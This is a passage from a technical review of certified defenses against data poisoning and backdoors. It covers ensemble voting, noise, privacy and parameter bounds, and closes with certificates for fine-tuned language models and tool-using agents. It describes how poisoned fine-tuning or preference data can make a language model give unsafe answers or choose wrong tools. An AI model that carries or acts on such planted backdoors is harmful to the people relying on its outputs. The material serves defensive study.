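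CIFAR-10's color photographs need larger subsamples. Jia and colleagues used s = 500 by default, which caps the radius at 69. They then used a network pre-trained on ImageNet to extract features from each photograph, and trained the base models on those features. This let them cut s to 100, and certified accuracy rose significantly. With this method, the certificate holds only if nobody has poisoned the pre-trained network.

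### Estimating the vote

Computing the label probabilities exactly would require training a base model on every possible subsample. This is infeasible because there are 50,000^500 ways to pick 500 samples from 50,000, a number with 2,350 digits. In practice the trainer draws perhaps 1,000 subsamples, trains a base model on each and counts the votes. The vote shares are only estimates of the probabilities, and overestimating the gap between the top two labels would make the certified radius too large.

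Jia and colleagues therefore replace the observed shares with confidence limits. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a count, gives a lower limit for the winning label's probability and an upper limit for each rival's. The radius formula then uses the gap between the winner's lower limit and the highest rival's upper limit. If the first does not exceed the second, the system abstains.

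The default confidence level of 99.9% applies to the whole test set at once, so there is at least a 99.9% chance that every certificate is correct. To achieve this, the method divides the allowed 0.1% chance of error among all the test images and classes. With 10,000 images and ten classes, each limit may have at most a one in 100 million chance of being wrong.

Using such strict confidence limits reduces the certified radius. Suppose 750 of 1,000 base models vote "truck" and 250 vote "building". The observed gap between the vote shares is 0.5, but the lower limit for "truck" is about 0.668 and the upper limit for "building" is about 0.332, so the usable gap is 0.34 and the radius falls from 28 to 18. Adding base models brings the limits closer to the observed shares. If all the base models agree, the radius is 40 with 100 of them, 65 with 1,000 and 68 with 10,000, compared with 69 if the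 vote shares were known exactly.

Raising the confidence level reduces the certified radius only slightly. If the same 0.1% had to cover a million photographs instead of 10,000, the radius of a unanimous vote among 1,000 base models would fall from 65 to 64. Jia and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the confidence level. But a buyer who computes certificates on live images has to decide in advance how many images the guarantee should cover.

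The 99.9% also depends on the trainer drawing the subsamples honestly. A contractor who drew several sets and kept the one with the most favorable votes would report radii that the statistics do not support. The buyer could not detect this from the votes and so has to trust the trainer or supervise the drawing.

### Why the radius cannot be larger

Jia and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight, meaning nobody can prove a larger radius from the label probabilities alone. For any amount of poisoning above the radius, they construct a training algorithm that produces the same two label probabilities on the delivered data, together with a poisoned dataset on which the winning label loses or ties.

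That algorithm is artificial because it votes for the runner-up whenever a subsample contains even one of the attacker's samples. In the truck example, with 28 altered images, nearly nine out of ten poisoned subsamples would contain exactly one altered image among 500. Few real networks would change their vote because of one image, so a real attack would probably need many more than 29. But proving that for a given network requires information about how the network learns, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues used in their certificates for label flips.

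Rose and Oprea's proof of tightness assumes that no two training samples are identical, which may not hold for buyers of aerial imagery. If the dataset contains duplicates, the certificate is still valid, but it may understate the true radius.

### One attacker, many predictions

Certified accuracy overstates the damage an attacker can do, because the attacker has to use the same poisoned samples against every test image. Wang and colleagues measured this effect for a single insertion or deletion. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate it for larger attacks.

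In their simplest example, three base models vote on three photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph gets two correct votes and one wrong vote, with the wrong vote coming from a different model each time. An attacker who controls one model can overturn the result for either of the two photographs it classified correctly. Any photograph could be one of those two, so none has a certificate of its own. But the attacker can't overturn the photograph that the model already got wrong, because the other two models both classify it correctly. At least one photograph therefore keeps its correct label, whichever model the attacker controls. Chen and colleagues call this kind of guarantee a collective certificate.

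For a real test set, they search for the attack that could change the most predictions at once. The attacker can poison training samples up to a fixed budget and is assumed to control every base model whose subsample contains at least one of them. Subtracting the largest number of predictions that could change from the total gives the number guaranteed to survive any attack within the budget, though which ones survive depends on the attack.

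Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the number of images. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into groups, find the worst attack on each group, and add up the damage. This total is at least as large as the damage any single attack could do, so the guarantee remains valid. With one image per group, the method reduces to ordinary certificates.

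Smaller groups of test images often gave better results, because the solver was limited to two seconds per image and could not finish the problem for all the images at once. On CIFAR-10, with 50 base models and no overlap between their training sets, ordinary certificates guaranteed 47.05% accuracy against ten insertions or deletions. Treating all 10,000 test images as one problem raised this to 48.48%, and splitting them into groups raised it to 51.13%. That improvement needs no extra training and is similar in size to the one Wang and colleagues obtained by training 1,600 base models.

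The two kinds of certificate suit different users. An agency that runs a model over thousands of images to estimate the number of trucks in a region can use a guarantee about the total. An analyst studying one photograph cannot, because the collective certificate does not show which predictions an attack would leave unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks on many predictions are more harmful, but a military saboteur may be content to hide one type of vehicle. The buyer could then compute a collective certificate over images of that vehicle only, though the benefit shrinks with fewer images.

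### Hash bagging

Random subsampling uses some images much more than others, a weakness that the label probabilities don't reflect. If the trainer draws 100 subsamples of 500 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each image appears in one subsample on average, but many appear in none, and by chance roughly 25 appear in six or more. An attacker who knew the draws could reach more than half of the base models by targeting ten well-chosen images from this heavily used group.

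Hash bagging, which Chen and colleagues propose as a remedy, limits how many base models any one sample can affect. The trainer can choose any subsample size s and any number of base models. A hash function, like the one in Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the n training samples into n/s non-overlapping subsamples. If the trainer wants more base models, a second hash function splits the same data differently, and so on. With 50,000 images, s = 500 and 250 base models, the trainer needs three hash functions. Inserting or deleting one image then changes at most three subsamples, one for each function, and altering an image changes at most six.

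Chen and colleagues compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 100 base models, each trained on about 500 images. In the table, "separate" means that each test image has its own certificate, calculated from the subsamples the trainer drew.

| Subsamples | Certificate | 5 insertions or deletions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Jia and colleagues | 13.95% | 10.50% | 5.67% |
| Random | Separate | 18.76% | 0% | 0% |
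| Random | Collective | 23.94% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash | Separate | 53.96% | 45.71% | 30.08% |
| Hash | Collective, in groups | 55.70% | 48.41% | 33.38% |

The comparison puts the certificate of Jia and colleagues at a disadvantage because it uses only 100 base models, while they used 1,000. With 100 models, the conservative bounds on the label probabilities remove much of the gap between the top two labels. The random subsamples gave 62.54% accuracy on clean data, so most of the correct answers had no certificate even at five changes.

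Jia and colleagues' certificate still covers some images at ten changes, while the two below it cover none, because the certificates protect different things. Theirs certifies the ideal vote over all possible subsamples, in which every image carries equal weight. The other two certify the 100 base models that the trainer actually built, against an attacker who knows which images they use. A supplier who can predict the draws, perhaps because the trainer always uses the same random seed, is such an attacker. The trainer should therefore draw the subsamples after the data arrive, using a seed that no supplier could have known.

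The additional hash functions do not explain the large jump from random to hashed subsamples. One hundred subsamples of 500 use each of the 50,000 images exactly once, so the trainer needed only one hash function, and hash bagging was the same as Deep Partition Aggregation. The new contribution in the last row is the collective certificate, which added 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues tested overlapping subsamples on bank telemarketing records, with each base model training on 5% of the data. At a level of poisoning where random subsamples had no certified accuracy left, 40 base models from two hash functions reached 52.4%, while 20 from a single function reached 58.1%. On images, too, adding base models helped only until the subsamples used each image once on average, after which certified accuracy declined slightly. Allowing overlap is useful mainly to a trainer who needs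 large subsamples for accuracy and would otherwise have too few base models to vote.

### Bagging compared with partitioning

Rose and Oprea show that the two certificates follow the same rule. Partitioning can be seen as picking one of the k partitions at random and training on it. The chance of picking a changed partition is the number of changed partitions divided by k, and the answer is safe if the gap is more than twice that chance.

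For the same amount of data per base model, bagging can in principle cover more altered samples than partitioning. With 50,000 images and 500 per model, partitioning gives 100 base models and a radius of at most 50 insertions or deletions. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this radius covers at most 25 altered images. The limit for bagging is higher, at 69, because an altered image takes the place of the original and counts as a single change.

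Getting close to 69 requires many base models. Training 1,000 of them on 500 images each means processing 500,000 images, ten times as many as partitioning does. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they list the computation required as a limitation of their approach. Separate computers can train the models in parallel, but the system also has to run all of them on every photograph it certifies. This may be acceptable for a satellite ground station, but it is harder to imagine on a drone.

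Bagging allows randomness in training because the label probabilities include it, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation requires deterministic training. Neither method allows the use of anything computed from the full training set.

Partitioning is easier to audit than bagging. Anyone with the data and the code can retrain the base models and should get identical votes, so any difference means that somebody departed from the procedure or that the hardware introduced randomness. A second run of bagging draws new subsamples, so a small difference in the votes may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that a certificate means little unless others can reproduce the prediction, and they fix the seed for every random operation. A contractor who uses bagging can do the same by choosing the seed after delivery and recording it. The buyer's auditor can then repeat the exact run, or draw fresh subsamples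 and check that the vote shares agree within the expected margin.

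## Certificates from added noise, privacy and direct analysis of training

Partitioning and bagging assume a base model is corrupted once it trains on a single bad sample. They count an image with one faint smudge the same as an image the attacker replaced entirely, and neither method limits what the trigger itself does to the input. Adding random noise to the data can account for both the size of a change and the trigger's effect on the input, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence training. Another approach follows the training of a single model step by step and bounds how far tampering could have shifted its parameters.

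### Noise on labels and images

Randomized smoothing was first used to protect trained models against small changes to their inputs. The system classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the altered input look much like noisy copies of the original, so the votes cannot differ by much.

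*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to training labels. The trainer flips each label at random with a fixed probability, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times, and averages the classifiers' answers. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.45, each label keeps its value 55% of the time and takes the other value 45% of the time, whether or not an attacker changed it beforehand. One hostile flip can therefore move a class's average vote by at most 10 percentage points. However, a classifier can learn only easy tasks when 45% of its labels are wrong.

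Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their method as the first classification algorithm with a certificate for each test input against any type of data poisoning. For classifiers based on linear regression, they also found a formula for the average over the random draws, so the trainer does not have to train a model for each one. The formula is fast, but it certifies fewer label flips than the classifier can withstand. As with SS-DPA, the certificate holds only if the images are clean.

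RAB, which Weber and colleagues published in 2023, adds noise to the images instead. The noise is Gaussian, the familiar bell-curve kind, and goes on every pixel of every training image. The certificate limits the total distance by which the attacker moves the training set. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, so changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each moves an image by a distance of 1. Moving m images by 1 each moves the whole dataset by √m. The largest distance the certificate covers is

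(σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 1 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the certified distance is 2.33, which covers five images each changed by a distance of 1. Covering 260 such images would take a σ of about 7. Noise of that size completely hides a picture whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

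BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, reduces the problem by combining noise with bagging. A small subsample contains few poisoned images, so the noise has fewer changes to mask. The noise replaces pixel values and labels with random ones. The certificate covers the poisoned samples and the trigger together, with each measured by the number of values the attacker changed. For example, if a subsample contains two altered images, each with three changed pixels and a flipped label, and the trigger changes three pixels of the input, the noise must mask 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 changed values.

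BagFlip treats the label as one more pixel, with the same number of possible values and the same chance of a random flip. Rose and Oprea point out that this prevents it from covering some common cases. For example, if pixels are either black or white, BagFlip cannot certify against label tampering in a task with ten classes.

### Four limits on the attacker

Rose and Oprea build a more general method, in work that the US Army Research Laboratory partly funded. They describe an attacker by four limits:

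- how many training samples the attacker may alter;
- how far each altered image may move;
- whether the attacker may also change the labels of those samples;
- how far the attacker may move the test input, for example by adding a trigger.

To train each base model, the trainer draws a random subsample and adds noise to its images, and to its labels if they are suspect. The system also adds noise to the input before each base model votes.

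A certificate requires a bound on how much the tampering could have changed the distribution of the noisy data. An f-divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. It takes the ratio of the probabilities they give each outcome, applies a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is one, and averages the result. The simplest example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give the same event. If the total variation is at most τ and the winner's lead exceeds 2τ, the tampering cannot have changed the answer, by the same reasoning as for bagging.

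Total variation is the β = 1 case of the hockey-stick divergence. For densities p and q and a number β ≥ 0, this divergence is the integral of max(p − βq, 0), minus max(1 − β, 0). If the trainer knows the exact divergence for every β, the resulting certificate is the largest provable from the vote shares alone.

The difficulty is that there are far too many possible subsamples to compare one by one. Rose and Oprea group them by c, the number of altered samples they contain, bound the divergence within each group and take a weighted average. For Gaussian noise and no label changes, the bound on total variation is

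τ = sum over c of P(c) × ( 2Φ(d/2) − 1 ), with d = √(c × a² + b²) / σ.

P(c) is the probability that a subsample contains c altered samples, a is the limit on how far each training image may move, b is the limit for the test input, and Φ is the normal distribution function.

For the photograph of a truck with a lead of 0.5, plain bagging with 50,000 images and subsamples of 500 certified the prediction against 28 altered images. Suppose each alteration can move an image by at most 0.5 and the trainer adds noise with σ = 0.5. A subsample with one altered image then counts as 0.38 of a lost vote instead of a whole one, and the radius rises to 83 altered images. If the attacker can also move the photograph itself by 0.25, the radius falls to 24, because the trigger affects every base model, even those trained on clean subsamples. If the attacker can move it by 0.5, there is no certificate. These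 radii are calculated from total variation alone, and using the full set of divergences can give larger ones. The calculations also keep the lead at 0.5, although noise usually narrows the lead in practice.

This guarantee covers every input within the distance limit, whereas plain partitioning and bagging certify only the exact input. A buyer can compute certificates on clean test photographs and know that no trigger within that limit would change the certified answers, even if the delivered data contains a backdoor within the guarantee's other limits.

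Visible triggers are rarely small enough for the certificate to cover. In backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea limited the trigger to a distance of 0.5. A 4-by-4-pixel patch that shifts each color value by half the brightness range changes the image by a distance of about 3.5, seven times that limit. The certificate is better suited to faint patterns that a supplier might spread across an image than to an emblem on a uniform.

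The strongest backdoor result is for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with distance limits of 1 on both the training images and the trigger. Certified accuracy was over 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned (about 260 of 13,007), while RAB certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% were poisoned. At 2%, RAB needs about 11 times as much noise because it trains on all 260 poisoned images, whereas a subsample of 100 images contains two on average.

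On the full set of ten digits, the certified radii were much larger than plain bagging's when each alteration was limited to a distance of 1, but the advantage nearly disappeared at a distance of 2. With no poisoning, plain bagging was always more accurate. Label noise helped only when there were two classes, since the label is the only source of information about what the model should learn. On the 1s and 7s, combining heavy label and image noise gave some certificates with up to 3.5% of the training images (about 455) altered.

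Rose and Oprea's guarantee covers an attacker who replaces samples, but not one who inserts or deletes them. It therefore doesn't cover a supplier who withholds every winter photograph or adds images to a delivery. To detect either, the buyer would need an independent record of which images the delivery should contain. As with bagging, the buyer must also trust the trainer to draw the subsamples and the noise honestly.

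### Privacy as protection against poisoning

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It requires training to produce nearly the same distribution of models with or without that record. This also helps defend against poisoning, because a single poisoned record can have little effect on the model.

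Formally, a randomized training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that one record has less influence. DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. At each step, it picks a random batch of samples and computes how each would adjust the model's parameters. It scales down any adjustment above a fixed size, sums all the adjustments, and adds Gaussian noise to the total.

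The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of bad records grows. Xie, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use the standard rule for groups. For r records, ε becomes rε and δ becomes

δ × (e^(rε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose that 72% of models trained this way would answer "truck" and 8% would answer "building". Poisoning r records can divide the first share by at most e^(rε) and multiply the second by at most the same factor. Ignoring δ, the answer is safe while r is below ln(72/8) / (2ε), which allows one record at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. The trainer can ignore δ only when r is small. With ε = 1, a δ of 0.00001 grows to 0.13 for ten records and to 0.95 for 12, and a δ that large means the definition rules out almost nothing.

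Much of this loss comes from describing the training method by a single pair of numbers. Any method satisfies many pairs (ε, δ) at once, and the best pair to use depends on the size of the attack and the vote shares. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, therefore use the method's whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ(ε) for every ε. With p₁ and p₂ again the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, the answer is safe if

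max over ε of e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) × (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is a lower limit on the winner's share after poisoning, and the second is a lower limit on the combined share of every class except the runner-up. If the two add up to more than one, the winner's share must be larger than the runner-up's.

Saxena and colleagues also avoid the group rule. They calculate a separate profile for every mix of insertions and deletions. Ten changes therefore require 11 cases, from ten insertions to ten deletions, and the certificate must hold in all of them. For DP-SGD, they prove that no analysis can do better without examining what happens inside the training process.

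They also found an error in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. The certificate's proof assumed that r bad records could push a training step no further than one could, but they can push it up to r times as far. The guarantee was therefore stronger than the proof supported. A buyer who relies on a certificate should have a specialist check its proof.

Saxena and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and continued its training on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, so their certificates assume that the starting network is clean. They report that with their settings each training step behaves much like one with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise. Under that approximation, a vote of 90% to 10% withstands about 26 insertions or deletions after eight passes through CIFAR-10 and about 19 after 15 passes. The number falls because the bad records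 can influence the model again on each pass.

This approach does not partition the training set, but it still needs many models. The vote shares describe what private training would produce on average, so the trainer has to estimate them by repeating the training many times with fresh randomness. The buyer must also trust that the trainer limited the adjustments and added the noise at every step.

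Privacy profiles make it easy to combine different protections in one certificate. Saxena and colleagues use them to add protection against small triggers to Deep Partition Aggregation. The base models vote on noisy copies of the input. If r insertions and deletions affect at most r of the k partitions, and the trigger alone could shift the vote by at most t, the total shift is at most

r/k + (1 − r/k) × t.

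With 100 partitions, ten changes and the earlier trigger of 0.25, t is 0.197 and the total is 0.278, so the winner needs a lead of more than 0.555. Without a trigger, a lead of just over 0.2 is enough. Unlike Rose and Oprea's main method, this combination covers insertions and deletions, and the trainer trains the base models only once.

### Bounding the parameters of a single model

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model trained in the ordinary way. During training, the method also computes a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. These limits contain every value the parameter could have reached if someone had tampered with up to n training samples in a specified way. The tampering can involve making small changes to samples or their labels, removing samples, or replacing them entirely.

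For example, a parameter might start at 0.5, and a clean training step might move it to 0.48. The attacker may have altered two of the 100 images in the batch. If each altered image can shift its own adjustment by at most 1, the average adjustment shifts by at most 0.02. A learning rate of 0.1 scales that shift down to 0.002, so the parameter must end up between 0.478 and 0.482. The next step starts from an uncertain value, so even the clean images produce a range of possible adjustments, and the limits widen again.

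At the end of training, the limits define a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. To certify an input, the buyer checks that every model in the box gives the same answer. The buyer can repeat this check for any number of inputs without retraining.

Keeping the limits typically less than doubles the training time, but the box is often much too large. For each parameter, the method assumes that the attacker picked the samples that would move that parameter furthest, although no single set of bad samples is likely to be the worst for all parameters. The excess builds up with every step. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. Guarantees were also weaker for the loss function that most multi-class classifiers use than for regression or two-class tasks.

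The certificate assumes the same starting parameters, training settings and sample order with and without tampering. It therefore holds only for one particular run and doesn't cover a backdoor already in a pre-trained starting model. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the run, including the random seed, so the trainer doesn't need to keep the seed secret. Sosnin and colleagues also suggest combining their method with partitioning, which might show that a base model can withstand several bad samples before its vote changes.

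More precise calculations can shrink the box. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove the excess entirely by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training sample records whether the attacker altered it, and others describe the altered sample and the resulting parameters. The solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage.

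If the solver finishes, the result is sound and complete. Sound means that every certificate is true, which also holds for the interval method. Complete means that if an input has no certificate, the solver has found an attack within the limits. The same approach can measure the worst possible error over a whole test set, or the worst a backdoor could do to chosen inputs. As in the interval method, each poisoned sample must replace an original one in the training order, so the certificates don't cover attacks that add samples.

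Problems of this kind are NP-hard, and they grow with the length of training. A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need on the order of 20 million yes-or-no variables, by the size estimates in *Abstract Gradient Training*. Sosnin and colleagues achieved exact certification for small linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. They present the method as a proof of concept that can show where faster methods lose precision.

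### Certifying that a sample is poisoned

A buyer might prefer to find the poisoned samples and remove them. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this, with its own guarantees. Because a trigger has to work reliably, a model with a backdoor tends to stay confident about a triggered image when noise is added, while its confidence in ordinary images drops more. The detector relies on this difference.

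The buyer first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor. RPP then adds random noise to each training image several times. The image's score is the largest change in any class's predicted probability, averaged over the repetitions. If a photograph of a soldier with a patch gets 0.99 for "civilian" without noise and about 0.98 with it, its score is about 0.01. An ordinary photograph whose top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70 scores at least 0.20. RPP flags images with low scores.

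To choose the cutoff, RPP computes the same score on a separate set of clean images. If 5% of those fall below the cutoff, about 5% of the clean images in the suspect data should too, and Lin and colleagues prove a probabilistic upper limit on this false alarm rate. They also derive a condition under which RPP is certain to detect a backdoored sample. Neither guarantee covers the finished model's predictions, so RPP provides no certified radius.

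False alarms can still outnumber real detections. If 200 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 5,000 clean images. Even if RPP caught every poisoned image, only about one in 26 flagged images would be poisoned, and analysts would have to review or discard the rest.

Lin and colleagues designed RPP for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others, as missile launchers would be rarer than trucks. They found that this imbalance makes backdoors easier to plant and harder to detect. On handwritten digits with nine rare classes, activation clustering, an older detector, caught 61.8% of poisoned samples when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. SCALE-UP, another detector, caught all poisoned samples at a ratio of 100 to one but also flagged 84.3% of clean ones. RPP did significantly better than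 existing defenses in tests covering five image datasets and ten attacks.

The guarantees depend on a clean calibration set that resembles the suspect data, which the buyer has to get from someone other than the suspected supplier. They also assume one trigger, one target class, and an attacker who can tamper with the data but not the training process.

Filtering the data first can also invalidate a partition or bagging certificate. The preliminary model is trained on the whole dataset, so one inserted image could change which clean images RPP removes from every partition. A certificate computed on the filtered data covers only tampering with that filtered data, and does not show what the model would have predicted if the supplier had delivered clean data.

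### Certificates without an ensemble

A contractor will often deliver a single model trained in the usual way. Of these methods, only Abstract Gradient Training and exact mixed-integer certification can certify such a model's predictions. The first works on ordinary neural networks, but in practice it gives useful guarantees mainly after short training with large batches. The second gives exact results for small linear models. If only the labels are suspect, two other methods also work without an ensemble. The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies to classifiers based on linear regression, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a single, infinitely wide network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. None of these results is for anything close to a large object detector trained for many passes over a million satellite images.

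## Certificates for language models

Most of the certificates described so far cover classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers teach a pre-trained language model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example requests and answers. Organizations typically collect these examples from crowdworkers or open-source communities and struggle to vet them, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). The examples are therefore an obvious target for a supplier who wants to poison the model.

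### From one label to a whole answer

Partitioning works for language models if the trainer fine-tunes each base model on its own partition of the data. The base models vote on the first token after the prompt. The winning token is added to the text, and they vote on the next one, repeating until the answer is complete.

Each vote has a certified radius, calculated as for an image. But the radius for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If poisoning changes the third token, the base models receive different input from then on, and the radii of the later tokens no longer apply.

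The certificate for a whole answer is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens. Suppose four tokens have radii of 8, 6, 9 and 2. If the attacker makes two changes, the first token stays the same, so the vote on the second token starts from the same text and gives the same result, and so on through the fourth. With three changes, the fourth token might differ, so the proof no longer holds.

One close vote can ruin the certificate for a long answer, and close votes are common because several words often fit equally well. If 11 base models continue a sentence with "truck" and nine with "vehicle", the radius is at most one, although either word would do.

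A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens, a number with 470 digits. For a classifier with ten classes, preventing any change to the label is nearly the same task as preventing one particular wrong label. The two tasks are very different for text, because most changes to an answer are harmless rewordings and a few are dangerous.

### Stability and validity

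In February 2026 researchers published Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), a method that treats stability and validity as separate guarantees. An answer is stable at a given amount of poisoning if no attack of that size can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack of that size can make the model produce a particular harmful output that the buyer names in advance.

A laboratory procedure that calls for 2.3 grams of a chemical needs stability, because 2.2 grams would be a different procedure. Validity is the more useful guarantee for advice on cleaning a kitchen, which can begin with "You" or "To" but must never tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia.

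To certify validity against a harmful phrase, TPA takes the phrase one token at a time. It gives the base models the prompt and the part of the phrase before that token, counts their votes, and calculates how many changes to the training data would make the harmful token win. The radius for the phrase is the smallest of these numbers. This is cautious because an attacker has to win every vote, not just the easiest, to produce the whole phrase.

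The guarantee covers only the wording on the buyer's list, at the point in the answer where the buyer tested it. A poisoned model can give the same dangerous advice in other words without violating the certificate. The validity guarantee therefore suits fixed-form outputs, such as commands to software, better than free prose.

### Counting the votes against a named token

Deep Partition Aggregation measures the gap between the two leading classes, whereas TPA measures how far the harmful token, which may have no votes, is from winning.

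Suppose 20 base models complete the sentence "The vehicle is", and the buyer wants to rule out "friendly". Nine vote for "hostile", eight for "unidentified", three for "moving" and none for "friendly". The stability radius is zero because one changed vote could put "unidentified" ahead.

The attacker who wants "friendly" has to overtake both leading tokens. The cheapest way is to take votes from whichever token is ahead and give them to "friendly":

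| Changed votes | "hostile" | "unidentified" | "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Six changed votes produce only a tie, so if "friendly" loses ties, its validity radius is six. In general, write n_c for the votes of token c and t for the harmful token. With r changed votes, t can win outright only if

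sum over c ≠ t of max(0, n_c − (n_t + r − 1)) ≤ r.

The left side is the number of votes the attacker must remove from the other tokens to bring each below t, and the attacker can remove only r. For r = 6 the left side is 4 + 3 = 7, which is more than the attacker can remove. For r = 7 it is 3 + 2 = 5, so the attack succeeds.

As with images, the radius counts insertions and deletions and assumes that one bad sample is enough to control a base model.

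### Certifying which tool an agent uses

TPA's developers first tested it on an agent, a language model that operates other software by issuing tool calls. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each partition using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the pre-trained parameters unchanged. For each request, they counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful.

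The median radius was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training set. The limit for 500 partitions is 250, so at least half of the test requests had almost unanimous votes. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

Each partition had 100 examples for 150 tools, so none could include an example of every tool. The base models probably agreed so often because they all started from the same pre-trained model, which the certificate assumes is clean. The median radius of 249 doesn't account for whether the ensemble chose the right tool. It chose the wrong one for a third of the requests, so certified accuracy may fall to 50% at a different radius.

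Choosing among 150 tools is still close to ordinary classification, but an agent also has to fill in the details of a call, such as the coordinates for a satellite image request. A buyer who cares about those details needs a certificate that covers them too.

Speed is the main practical obstacle. One answer took 150 seconds when a single graphics processor ran the 500 base models one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model without fine-tuning. Running them all at once on separate hardware would cut the time to about 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

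### Certifying longer answers

The other main experiment covered preference training, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A labeling firm that supplies these comparisons could poison them by marking the worse answer as better.

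TPA's developers split a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic into 20 partitions and trained base models of one to four billion parameters. They measured how often poisoning could not change the first token of an answer, and the average number of opening tokens they could certify. The first token matters because a model that begins with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" often goes on to give a harmful answer. The table gives the results for the smallest model, OLMo-1B. "Run-off" is the second round of voting that Rezaei and colleagues introduced.

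| Changes to the training data | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, plain partitioning | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| First token stable, run-off | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Stable opening in tokens, plain partitioning | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Stable opening in tokens, run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| First token of an unsafe answer blocked, TPA | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |

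Even against a single change, plain partitioning certified only about the first six tokens, fewer than most sentences contain. Against nine changes, it certified half a token on average, because more than half of the answers had no certified token. Gemma2-2B, a model twice the size, did worse, with only 9.6% of first tokens stable at nine changes. With 20 base models, no certificate could cover more than ten changes.

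Validity held over longer stretches of text. The experiment used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answer to each prompt as the harmful output. At every position, the test assumed that the model had already written the unsafe answer up to that point. TPA could rule out the next unsafe token for an average of about 21 tokens against one change and nine tokens against nine changes.

A collective certificate, like the one Chen and colleagues developed for images, guaranteed robustness to many more changes. For OLMo-1B, an attacker who has to use the same poisoned data against 100 prompts at once cannot produce the unsafe first token in more than 1% of them with nine changes. TPA's developers suggest using this certificate for conversations, where an attack succeeds only if the poisoned model gives bad advice and then confirms it when the user asks "Are you sure?" As with images, the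 collective certificate does not show which answers are safe.

In TPA, waiting for every base model to vote before each token is slow. Voting on five-token phrases instead gave similar guarantees for validity with about a fifth of the computation. Voting on much longer phrases would fail because base models rarely choose exactly the same long phrase.

In the phrase experiments, later phrases in an answer were often easier to certify than earlier ones, because the models tended to fall back on a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help. They did this more often when the partitions were small. A long certified answer is of no use to an analyst if it only refuses the request.

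### A test with far more poison

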